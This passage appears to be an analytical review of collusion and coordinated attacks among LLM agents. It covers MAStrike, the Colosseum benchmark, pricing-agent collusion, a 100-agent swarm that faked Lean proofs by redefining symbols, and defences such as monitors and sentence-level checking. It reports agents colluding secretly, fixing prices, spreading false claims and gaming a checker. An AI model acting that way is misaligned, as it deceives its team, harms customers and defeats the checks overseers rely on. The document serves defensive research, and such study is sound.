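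In the bank, the attacker can compromise six agents, which form 64 coalitions (2⁶). The researchers tested them all and call the resulting scores exact, but the scores are exact only for the measured success rates, which depend on 20 tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring pair out of 15 also favours pairs that were lucky in the tests. This doesn't inflate the 61.8 per cent success rate if the researchers measured it in new runs, but it may mean that MAStrike missed better pairs.

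The other two systems each seem to have ten checking specialists, and therefore 1,024 possible coalitions. The researchers tested 64 of these, favouring small ones. If those 64 included all 56 coalitions of up to two agents, at most eight were larger.

Testing only single agents and pairs can miss attacks that need three agents. Suppose an attack always succeeds when the attacker has compromised three particular agents and never otherwise. Each of the three has a true Shapley value of one third, but these tests would give each a value of zero. This matters little when k is 2, since no pair could carry out the attack. With a larger k, MAStrike could overlook the most dangerous group in the system.

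## Measuring collusion by its cost to the group in the Colosseum study

MAStrike counted an attack as successful only if it made the system use a particular tool. But colluding agents can also do harm without doing anything forbidden. For example, two agents in a team of programmers might privately agree to take the easy jobs and steer their colleagues towards the hard ones. Every job they take is permitted, so a red team has no single event to count as a successful attack.

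*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of collusion by giving agents a shared task whose best joint outcome can be computed. It compares that outcome with what the group achieved and checks whether the suspected colluders did better than the rest. It also uses a language model to rate the agents' messages, to compare the agents' plans with their actions.

### Regret and the coalition's gain

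Regret is the best joint reward the group could have attained minus the reward it achieved. Suppose six agents could earn at most 100 points together, with 30 going to two of them and 70 to the other four. If the two collude, their own reward rises to 40 but the total falls to 82. Regret is then 100 − 82 = 18, and the colluders gain 40 − 30 = 10. The other four agents lose 28 points, of which 10 go to the colluders and 18 go to nobody.

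Regret alone can't prove collusion, because ordinary mistakes also lower the total.

| | The two agents | The other four | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint outcome | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistakes by everyone | 25 | 57 | 82 | 18 |
| Collusion | 40 | 42 | 82 | 18 |

Colosseum measures who benefits using coalition advantage, which is different from the gain of 10. An agent's individual regret is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the other agents' average individual regret minus the colluders' average. If the colluders could each have earned 2 more points this way and the others 7 more, the advantage is 5.

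This measure misses some of the harm. Suppose a colluder talks an honest agent out of a job worth 10 points to it and then takes that job. The honest agent takes the best job left, worth 6. If claiming a job that another agent has taken carries a heavy penalty, the honest agent could not have done better given the others' choices. Its individual regret is therefore zero, although it lost 4 points because of the colluder.

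### Three shared tasks

Nakamura and colleagues use distributed constraint optimization problems so that they can compute the best outcome. In these problems, each agent makes its own choices, the value of a choice can depend on what others choose, and the group's reward is the sum of these values. The simplest of the three tasks has a single round of choices. If six agents each pick one of seven jobs or none, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all.

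That task is modelled on Jira, a program that software teams use to assign work. Agents earn more for urgent jobs, incur a cost that depends on their skills, and lose points if two of them claim the same job. One agent's cost, for example, was 1.12 for a review that suited it and between 24 and 60 for jobs in an unfamiliar area.

In the hospital task, departments schedule patients while a separate agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. Each patient who completes treatment earns 1,000 points minus one for each hour it took, and each missed step subtracts 500. In the third task, agents schedule meetings so that as many people as possible can attend.

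The agents take turns talking on a public channel, then act. In some runs, two of them also share a private channel. The judge, GPT-5.4, rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, using three differently worded sets of questions.

Three people also rated 36 transcripts. On two of the sets, the judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did. On the third, its rank correlation with the consensus was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for a person. With so few transcripts, that gap could be due to chance.

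### What a private channel changed

A red team that tells two agents to collude learns what they can do, but not whether they would collude without being told. The researchers gave a private channel to two randomly chosen agents in each group. In the "prompted" runs, these agents were told to maximise their combined reward. In the "unprompted" runs, they kept their ordinary cooperative instructions, with no hint that they should use the channel to collude. The table compares both kinds of run with runs that had no private channel.

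| | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

According to the paper's abstract, most models tend to collude when they have a private channel. The count of 11 models is weak support for this, because if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of 19 would rise about 32 per cent of the time. For the prompted runs, 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

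The averages in the paper's appendix show a similar pattern. When agents had no instructions to collude, the channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it or may have reduced it.

The increase in collusive talk is statistically solid, but some of it may be harmless. In the paper's example of an unprompted exchange, an agent tells its partner that it will take a job that suits it and suggests that the partner choose another to avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. In the prompted example, an agent proposes to keep nudging the others towards the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it. A rating of 2 on the judge's scale means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point is hard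 to interpret.

The private channel also gave two agents more opportunity to talk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of more talk from the effect of secrecy. They could do so by giving the pair an extra channel that everyone can read.

### Talk without action, and action without talk

Messages and actions can point in different directions, which gives four possible results.

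| | Messages suggest collusion | Messages look innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions favour the pair | Direct collusion | Hidden collusion |
| Actions do not favour the pair | Attempted collusion | No sign of collusion |

The researchers also call attempted collusion "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2, for example, had instructions to collude but gained little from it. A company that read only their messages would overestimate the damage.

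Hidden collusion is harder to establish. The paper argues that it is common in the unprompted runs, because the coalition's advantage rose in 11 models but the collusion rating rose by a full point in only two. However, its appendix describes unprompted collusion as mainly talk. The appendix is more convincing, because counting every increase in advantage, however tiny, includes many that are due to luck, while counting only full-point increases in the rating leaves out real but smaller changes.

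GPT-4.1 mini is the best candidate for hidden collusion. In 50 paired runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 4.30), while its collusion rating rose by only 0.13. But the researchers picked this model for extra runs because it had shown a large effect in the first ten. If the 50 runs include those ten, the 2.18 estimate is probably too high.

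A low rating can also mean that the judge missed collusion. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and the private channel did not change their rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents wrote longer messages, offered to coordinate more often, and received higher ratings. The judge may therefore notice collusion more easily in models that write more.

### Telling collusion from incompetence

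Most groups of agents fall short of the best possible outcome even when nobody colludes. Colosseum therefore runs the same problems with and without the private channel and compares the results. If an honest group would have scored 88 out of 100 in the worked example, only 6 of the 18 points of regret are due to collusion. The other 12 are points that imperfect agents would normally lose without colluding.

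Incompetence can also hide an attempt to collude. The Kimi K2 colluders gained little. To test whether this was because other agents had already taken the best jobs, the researchers let the colluders choose first. Their results hardly improved, and they passed up better choices. This suggests that they failed because they coordinated badly, not because the task prevented them from succeeding.

All these comparisons require knowing which agents belong to the coalition. In a real system, an auditor might have to check every pair, and six agents form 15 pairs. Even if all six were honest, the luckiest pair would probably look suspicious. The auditor would need to see the same pair do well repeatedly, or have an independent reason to suspect it.

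### Colluders who do not harm the total

The hospital task shows that colluders can benefit without measurably harming the group. The researchers gave coalitions three goals and measured the group's regret on a scale from 0 (the best possible result) to 1 (the worst).

| Coalition's instructions | Regret if it includes the provisioner | Regret if it has only departments |
|---|---|---|
| Gain secretly without harming the group | 0.04–0.09 | Close to that of honest groups |
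| Gain, whatever the effect on the group | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Harm the group, even at its own expense | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

The range of 0.04 to 0.09 matches that of honest groups. Coalitions that included the provisioner and sought their own gain usually had an advantage over the other agents, so an auditor who looked only at the group's total would miss them. Coalitions that set out to do harm, by contrast, sacrifice their own reward, so an auditor who measured who benefits could miss them.

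The provisioner is influential because every hospital depends on its supplies. MAStrike uses Shapley values to find such agents. Nakamura and colleagues instead compared coalitions with and without one, and they recommend monitoring these agents more closely.

Telling colluders to manipulate others did not necessarily help them. In a test with Kimi K2, they gained a larger advantage when told to maximise their combined reward than when told to deceive their colleagues.

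The researchers also tried three persuasion tactics in the Jira task: presenting bad choices as helpful advice, claiming authority, and offering favours. They conclude that persuasion generally helps colluders, because at least one tactic lowered the colluders' regret in eight of nine combinations of model and network layout. But if persuasion had no effect, the best of three tactics would still beat the baseline by chance about three times out of four. Across all 27 comparisons, the tactics lowered the colluders' average regret in 13 and raised it in 14. With five runs for each, these results don't show that persuasion works.

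In the meeting task, several attackers spread false claims, such as that someone was away all week. When they all lied about the same victim, more agents believed the lie as the number of attackers grew, but the group's schedule suffered less than one might expect. The group's reward fell further when each attacker chose a different victim, even though fewer agents believed the lies.

### Reporting private agreements

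The researchers tested a monitor that reads the private channel and reports any suspicious agreement on the public one. Across 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, the monitor reduced coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The true reduction could plausibly be from 0.7 to 6.1, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The monitor has instructions to report any private agreement between agents about who does which job, whether or not it harms the others, so it would also report two honest agents who were trying not to duplicate work. The test doesn't show how often this would happen, because every pair tested had instructions to collude.

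The researchers gave all agents a trustworthy record of the victim's availability to counter false claims. Agents had believed the lie in 8 of 40 cases, but with the record they believed it in none. This defense works without identifying the liars, but it requires a record that they can't change.

### Sellers that agree on prices

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack the AI company Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* counts the hack among the most prominent incidents of the past year. Two experiments published shortly after the hack show how harmful coordination can develop when no red team has asked for it.

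Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents act as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, called a Bertrand game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

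Similar evidence came earlier from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions strongly affected how high the prices went.

Nobody told the pricing agents to collude, but fixing prices served their assigned goal. In Colosseum's unprompted runs, the agents' goal was the group's reward, so colluding at the group's expense would have gone against their instructions. The pricing results therefore don't show that agents will act against a team they have been told to help.

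Anthropic also removed all direct communication between the sellers. They still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but identical prices alone don't prove it, since sellers in perfect competition would also charge the same price, equal to their cost. The test is how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

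Agents that run on the same model may also charge the same price simply because they behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. This similarity doesn't always lead to cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

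Regret for the whole group can miss the harm from price-fixing. Suppose sellers pay 10 for each unit of a product, and 100 customers would each pay up to 20 for one. At a price of 10, the customers gain 1,000 in total and the sellers gain nothing. If the sellers agree on 15, each side gains 500. The total is still 1,000, so regret is zero, although customers have lost half their gain. If the group consists only of the sellers, the agreement counts as an improvement. Consumer surplus, one of the measures in the simulated car market, would show the loss.

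### A hundred agents and a faulty checker

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of cheating in a swarm of 100 agents that were supposed to help one another. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Their instructions prohibited cheating. They had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a way to report problems.

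The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour, according to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026). One agent then found it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its own submission, which turned a difficult statement into a trivial one. The checker looked for forbidden keywords and confirmed that the code ran, but didn't fully check that the proof established the original statement. It accepted the fake proof and added it to the library, where other agents could copy the trick. Some agents also shared the trick in private messages. The agents got through the other 34 problems within 27 minutes.

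Infobae gives the following breakdown of the agents' behaviour.

| Behaviour | Agents |
|---|---|
| Deliberately used the flaw | 9 |
| Resisted at first, then used it after seeing others get ahead | 5 |
| Refused to use it, and in some cases reported it | 24 |
| Never noticed it | 62 |

The figure in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* is a share of all 100 agents, but 62 of them didn't know about the flaw and so couldn't knowingly cheat. Of the 38 that knew, 14 used it, or about 37 per cent. The true rate for such agents could be quite different, because these 38 influenced one another and all came from a single swarm.

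The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the agents that objected not only refused but also audited suspicious proofs, warned other agents, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed fixes for the checker. These efforts did not save the remaining problems. For objections to be effective, the system would have needed a way to act on them quickly, such as suspending new library entries while somebody examined a disputed proof.

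Much of this cheating was probably imitation rather than collusion. An agent could copy the trick from the library without agreeing on anything with its inventor, and the agents were competing to solve the problems. The private messages come closer to collusion, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many agents learned the trick from a message and how many found it in the library.

Colosseum's method can't measure the damage here, because nobody knows the best attainable result. Some of the 71 statements were conjectures that no mathematician had ever proved. The faulty checker gave the agents a perfect score, so regret based on its count would be zero. If only genuine proofs count, the shortfall is at most 34 and could be much smaller, depending on how many of the remaining statements the agents could have proved honestly.

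The DeepMind researchers argue that taking away agents' legitimate channels would only drive them to secret ones, and that developers should instead provide channels that developers can monitor. Colosseum's test of a monitor gives this some support. But the library and messages in DeepMind's study carried both the trick and the warnings about it, and a single swarm with every channel open can't show which had the stronger effect. Researchers could test this by running several swarms with the same faulty checker and closing the library in some, the private messages in others, and the complaints channel in the rest.

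## How coordinated attacks compare with single-agent attacks

Testing whether coordination makes an attack worse requires a lone attacker for comparison, which the main studies described so far rarely include.

| Study | Who controls the attackers | How many | What they exploit | Damage measured, with result | Single-agent attack as baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research, fake audit | One attacker | 3 names | Trust in corroboration | Agents that complied: "many" | No |
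| Karten, Crow and Jin, car market | One principal | 3, 6 or 9 names out of 12 | Reputations that start afresh | Share of revenue: under 5% to 17% | No |
| Xiong and colleagues, agent registry | Unknown, inferred from shared funding | 59–91% of reviewers | Feedback that costs almost nothing | Scores: median fall of 11 points on Ethereum without the suspect feedback | No |
| Tao and colleagues, team discussions | The red team | 2 of 5 agents | Conformity | Wrong answers: about 15 points more with a joint plan | No, two separate attackers |
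| Ren and colleagues, social platform | A fraud group | 10 among 100 users | Trust in endorsements and private chats | Users defrauded: 17% without collusion, 41% with it | No, ten attackers without collusion |
| Xu and colleagues, MAStrike | One attacker | 2 agents | Reliance on other agents' reports | Forbidden actions: 51–62% of attempts | Partly, in the scoring stage |
| Nakamura and colleagues, Colosseum | Nobody outside the group | 2 agents per group | A private channel | Colluders' advantage: up in 15 of 19 models told to collude | No, the same task without the channel |

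MAStrike comes closest to comparing coordinated attacks with single-agent ones, because its Shapley values depend on success rates for agents compromised one at a time. But those rates come from overwriting the agents' outputs, so they aren't directly comparable with the success rates of the final attacks on pairs.

Huang and colleagues, Kavathekar and colleagues, and Jamshidi tested both lone attackers and groups, but in each case the lone attacker and the group also differed in some other way, such as how many messages they sent or what counted as success.

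### Four claims in one

The claim that coordinated attacks do more harm than single-agent attacks can mean that harm increases with the number of agents, names or messages, or with better planning. The first three can increase harm without a joint plan. Ten agents can approach ten victims at once, and each may have access to different tools or records. Ten names can make one person's opinion look like a consensus. Ten senders usually send more messages than one, which gives them more chances to succeed.

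Real attacks combine these advantages in different ways. In the fake audit on Microsoft's network, a single attacker used three names and a plan. In the relay attack on the same network, six agents passed on one sender's message without planning anything together.

The distinction matters when choosing a defence because a posting limit reduces only the number of messages, while an identity check reduces only the number of names.

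### An experiment that separates them

Suppose a red team wants an agent to approve a false invoice, and the attackers may send the agent 12 messages in total. The red team runs the attack under four conditions. The success rates in the table are invented to show how to read such an experiment.

| Condition | Messages per name | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker with one name | 12 | 10% |
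| One attacker with four names | 3 | 25% |
| Four independent attackers, one name each | 3 | 20% |
| Four attackers with a joint plan, one name each | 3 | 40% |

The first two conditions differ only in the number of names, so extra names add 15 percentage points. The last two differ only in whether the attackers have a joint plan, so planning adds 20 points. About 100 runs per condition would give roughly an 80 per cent chance or better of detecting each effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

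Researchers who tested only the first and last conditions would find a 30-point difference and might attribute all of it to coordination. The 15 and 20 points don't add up to 30 because they are measured from different starting points. The 20 points from planning are measured against four attackers who already have four names, rather than a lone attacker with one.

The fixed total of 12 messages is essential. If each of the four attackers could send 12, the group would send 48, and a lone attacker with 48 messages might do nearly as well. The researchers could measure the effect of volume by repeating all four conditions with a larger budget.

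The victim should also see four accounts in every condition, with three staying silent when the attacker has only one name. Independent and coordinated attackers should all have the same false invoice and advice on persuasion. Otherwise, the effect of a better story could be mistaken for an effect of joint planning. Planners need to talk among themselves, and these private messages shouldn't count towards the 12 because the victim never sees them. The independent attackers should get equal computing time to prepare.

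In theory, one attacker with four fake identities should do as well as four attackers with a perfect joint plan. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that, in a model of a defender facing several attackers, a fully coordinated coalition can produce exactly the same range of outcomes as a single unrestricted attacker, while attackers who cannot coordinate have fewer options. A defender that is safe against the coalition is therefore also safe against independent attackers.

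Independent attackers cannot vary their stories together. Suppose two attackers each name either the manager or the accountant as the person who approved an invoice. If both choose at random, they contradict each other half the time. If both always name the manager, they agree, but the defender can learn to expect that story. With a joint plan, they can switch stories unpredictably and still agree.

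The gap between the invented figures of 25 and 40 per cent would therefore reflect practical limits, such as one model struggling to keep four characters consistent. The gap could also arise if the four attackers were compromised agents with different access, because one outsider using four names would lack that access.

The published studies cover only parts of this design. Tao and colleagues compared the last two conditions. Ren and colleagues did too, with malicious agents that were about as active as ordinary users, but they did not fix the number of messages that reached the victims. None of the studies in the first table compared the first two conditions, so they don't show how much a lone attacker gains from extra names when the number of messages stays the same.

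### A second test of joint planning

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also compares independent and coordinated attackers. As in Tao and colleagues' experiment, two of five agents were malicious and the team held three rounds of discussion. The team then voted on an answer. The researchers used 400 questions from each of three collections, which test general knowledge, common sense and logic.

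In the cooperative attack, each malicious agent saw what its ally had written in the previous round. If a language model judged the ally's argument to be strong, the agent endorsed it. Otherwise, the agent tried a new argument for the same wrong answer. The independent attackers did not coordinate in this way.

The cooperative attack succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61.4 per cent for the independent one. Luo and colleagues also tested the group attack from Tao and colleagues' study, and it succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time, about 3 points more than the independent attack. Tao and colleagues had found an advantage of about 15 points for their joint attacks.

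The two experiments used different models and arrangements of agents, but the attackers' goals may also explain the smaller gap. Luo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the team chose one particular wrong answer, so their independent attackers seem to have had the same target. Tao and colleagues' independent attackers may have supported different wrong answers. If this explains the difference, much of the benefit of a joint plan comes from agreeing on which answer to support, which attackers can do before the discussion starts.

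A plan could also add little in this vote, because two attackers who give the same answer start with two of the five votes and need to persuade only one honest agent to win 3 to 2.

Most of the gain from cooperation came when the agents ran on GPT-5 Nano, where it added 12.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 on Qwen-Plus and 1.5 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The independent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo already succeeded 94.5 per cent of the time on the logic questions, which left almost no room for improvement. But a high starting rate doesn't explain the small gain on Qwen-Plus, where independent attacks succeeded only 36 per cent of the time on average. The attackers ran on the same model as their victims, so Qwen-Plus may have been worse at cooperating or better at resisting coordinated attacks.

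The researchers repeated both attacks against five defences. The averages below cover all three models and all three sets of questions.

| Defence | Independent attack | Cooperative attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 67.2% | +5.8 |
| Challenger & Inspector | 47.8% | 52.4% | +4.6 |
| ARGUS | 46.3% | 47.8% | +1.5 |
| BlindGuard | 38.3% | 46.4% | +8.1 |
| G-Safeguard | 37.3% | 34.3% | −3.1 |
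| STAR | 19.1% | 19.2% | +0.1 |

Differences of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance. The first two defences add agents that review and correct other agents' messages. BlindGuard and G-Safeguard analyse the network of exchanges and isolate suspicious agents.

STAR, Luo and colleagues' own defence, checks every sentence for factual errors, corrects them, and excludes agents that make too many from the final vote. Cooperation gave the attackers no measurable advantage against it, probably because a false sentence is still false when an ally endorses it. The defence roughly doubled the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the models processed. It also works only on claims that a model can check, and a model could not tell from general knowledge whether the invented audit on Microsoft's network was real.

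### How damage grows with the number of attackers

The effect of adding attackers can vary widely with how many of them need to succeed. Suppose each attacker independently has a 20 per cent chance of corrupting a different check. In one system a single corrupted check is enough to cause harm, while in another the attackers must corrupt at least three.

| Number of attackers | One success is enough | Three must succeed |
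|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% |

In the first system, each new attacker adds less damage than the one before. In the second, the first few attackers do almost no damage, and the harm becomes serious only when there are many. The second system would therefore look safe in an experiment with three attackers. The attackers have no joint plan in either system, so a sharp rise in damage isn't evidence of coordination.

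The discussions Huang and colleagues studied resemble the first system, because the first attacker caused most of the damage. Majority votes are more like the second system, because one extra fake vote can change the outcome.

In the car market, the fraudster's share of revenue rose faster than the number of names it used, but the loss of honest sellers can explain this. Karten, Crow and Jin also found less trade with nine fake sellers than with three.

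On the social platform, increasing both the number of fraudsters and the number of users tenfold led to roughly ten times as many victims. The larger group had more users to approach, so the result doesn't show what would happen if 100 fraudsters competed for the same 100 users.

Adding attackers can make an attack less successful, as happened with some of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared with MAStrike. A small coalition chosen by MAStrike also outperformed larger ones chosen by these methods. The number of compromised agents is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the researcher also reports which agents were compromised.

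In some systems, the number of fake identities barely matters. In the rating system by Ramji and colleagues, for instance, splitting the same money among more fake customers doesn't make an attack cheaper.

### What coordination costs the attacker

Adding agents helps an attacker only if the gain exceeds the added cost. Suppose that in the invented experiment, running an agent costs 1 unit per attempt and an extra name costs 0.1 units.

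| Condition | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker with one name | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| One attacker with four names | 1.3 | 25% | 5.2 |
| Four independent attackers | 4 | 20% | 20 |
| Four attackers with a joint plan | 4 | 40% | 10 |

The coordinated group succeeds most often but uses no fewer resources per success than the lone attacker. An attacker with many possible victims would do best with one agent using four fake identities. The group makes more sense when there is only one valuable target, or when a failed attempt would alert the other possible victims.

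The expense and effort of a coordinated attack depend on how the attacker gets the agents. An outsider may be able to open new accounts almost for free, but compromising two agents inside a company requires two successful intrusions unless one method works on both. Coordinating the agents also takes work. In Luo and colleagues' attack, a language model had to assess the allies' arguments before the attackers could choose their next move.

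Groups can also undermine their own attacks. Agents without a shared plan may contradict one another, and even agents with one may carry it out badly, as the Kimi K2 colluders did in Colosseum, or drift from the task, as some of the fraudsters did on the social platform.

A larger group is easier to expose if catching one member leads to the others. If ten members each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Members may also leave matching traces, such as the fake auditors' messages, sent within eight seconds of each other, or the registry reviewers' shared source of funds. Disposable names reduce this risk if nothing connects them.

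Such traces don't always help the defender. In the results for Luo and colleagues' defences, cooperative attackers did slightly worse than independent ones against G-Safeguard but considerably better against BlindGuard, although both defences look at how agents interact. Mutual support that one detector flags as collusion can pass as ordinary agreement in another.

### When one message is enough

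An attacker can avoid most of these costs if the victims spread the attack themselves, as they did in the relay on Microsoft's network. Microsoft Research cites two earlier experimental frameworks, Prompt Infection and ClawWorm, in which malicious instructions also spread from agent to agent.

Suppose each agent has a 90 per cent chance of obeying such a message and, if it obeys, passes it to one new agent. On average, nine agents will obey before one refuses and the chain ends. If each agent that obeys passes it to two new agents instead, the average number obeying grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step. About 180 agents would obey in the tenth step alone, if there were enough new agents left to reach.

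This attack compromises many agents using one name and one initial message, without a joint plan. A defender who searched for secret agreements between the victims would find none, although the attack would look coordinated if they were counted as members of a coalition. In systems whose agents readily obey and forward messages, stopping the first message is likely to matter more than detecting collusion.

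### When several checks must fail together

The best argument for studying coordinated attacks is that some safeguards work by making a single failure harmless. If a payment needs approval from two agents, an attacker who corrupts only one cannot get it approved. A red team that tested one compromised agent at a time would report a success rate of zero, even if corrupting both was easy.

Influential agents don't always complement each other, even in MABench, which is built around this kind of safeguard. In a task that involved leaking personal data, Xu and colleagues found that the data engineer and the agent responsible for keeping systems running were both important, but the interaction between them was weak.

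Attackers also have more reason to coordinate when the checks are independent. Suppose a forged document fools each of two checkers 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both only 9 per cent of the time, so the attacker has a reason to prepare a different deception for each. But if the checkers run on the same model, read the same document and always make the same mistakes, one forgery fools both 30 per cent of the time, and a second attacker doesn't help.

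Before trying a joint attack, a red team can give both checkers the same forgery to see whether they fail together. If they usually do, the company should first make the checks more independent, for example by giving one checker a separate source of information. A lone attacker would then be less likely to succeed, and the joint attack would become the more important one to test.
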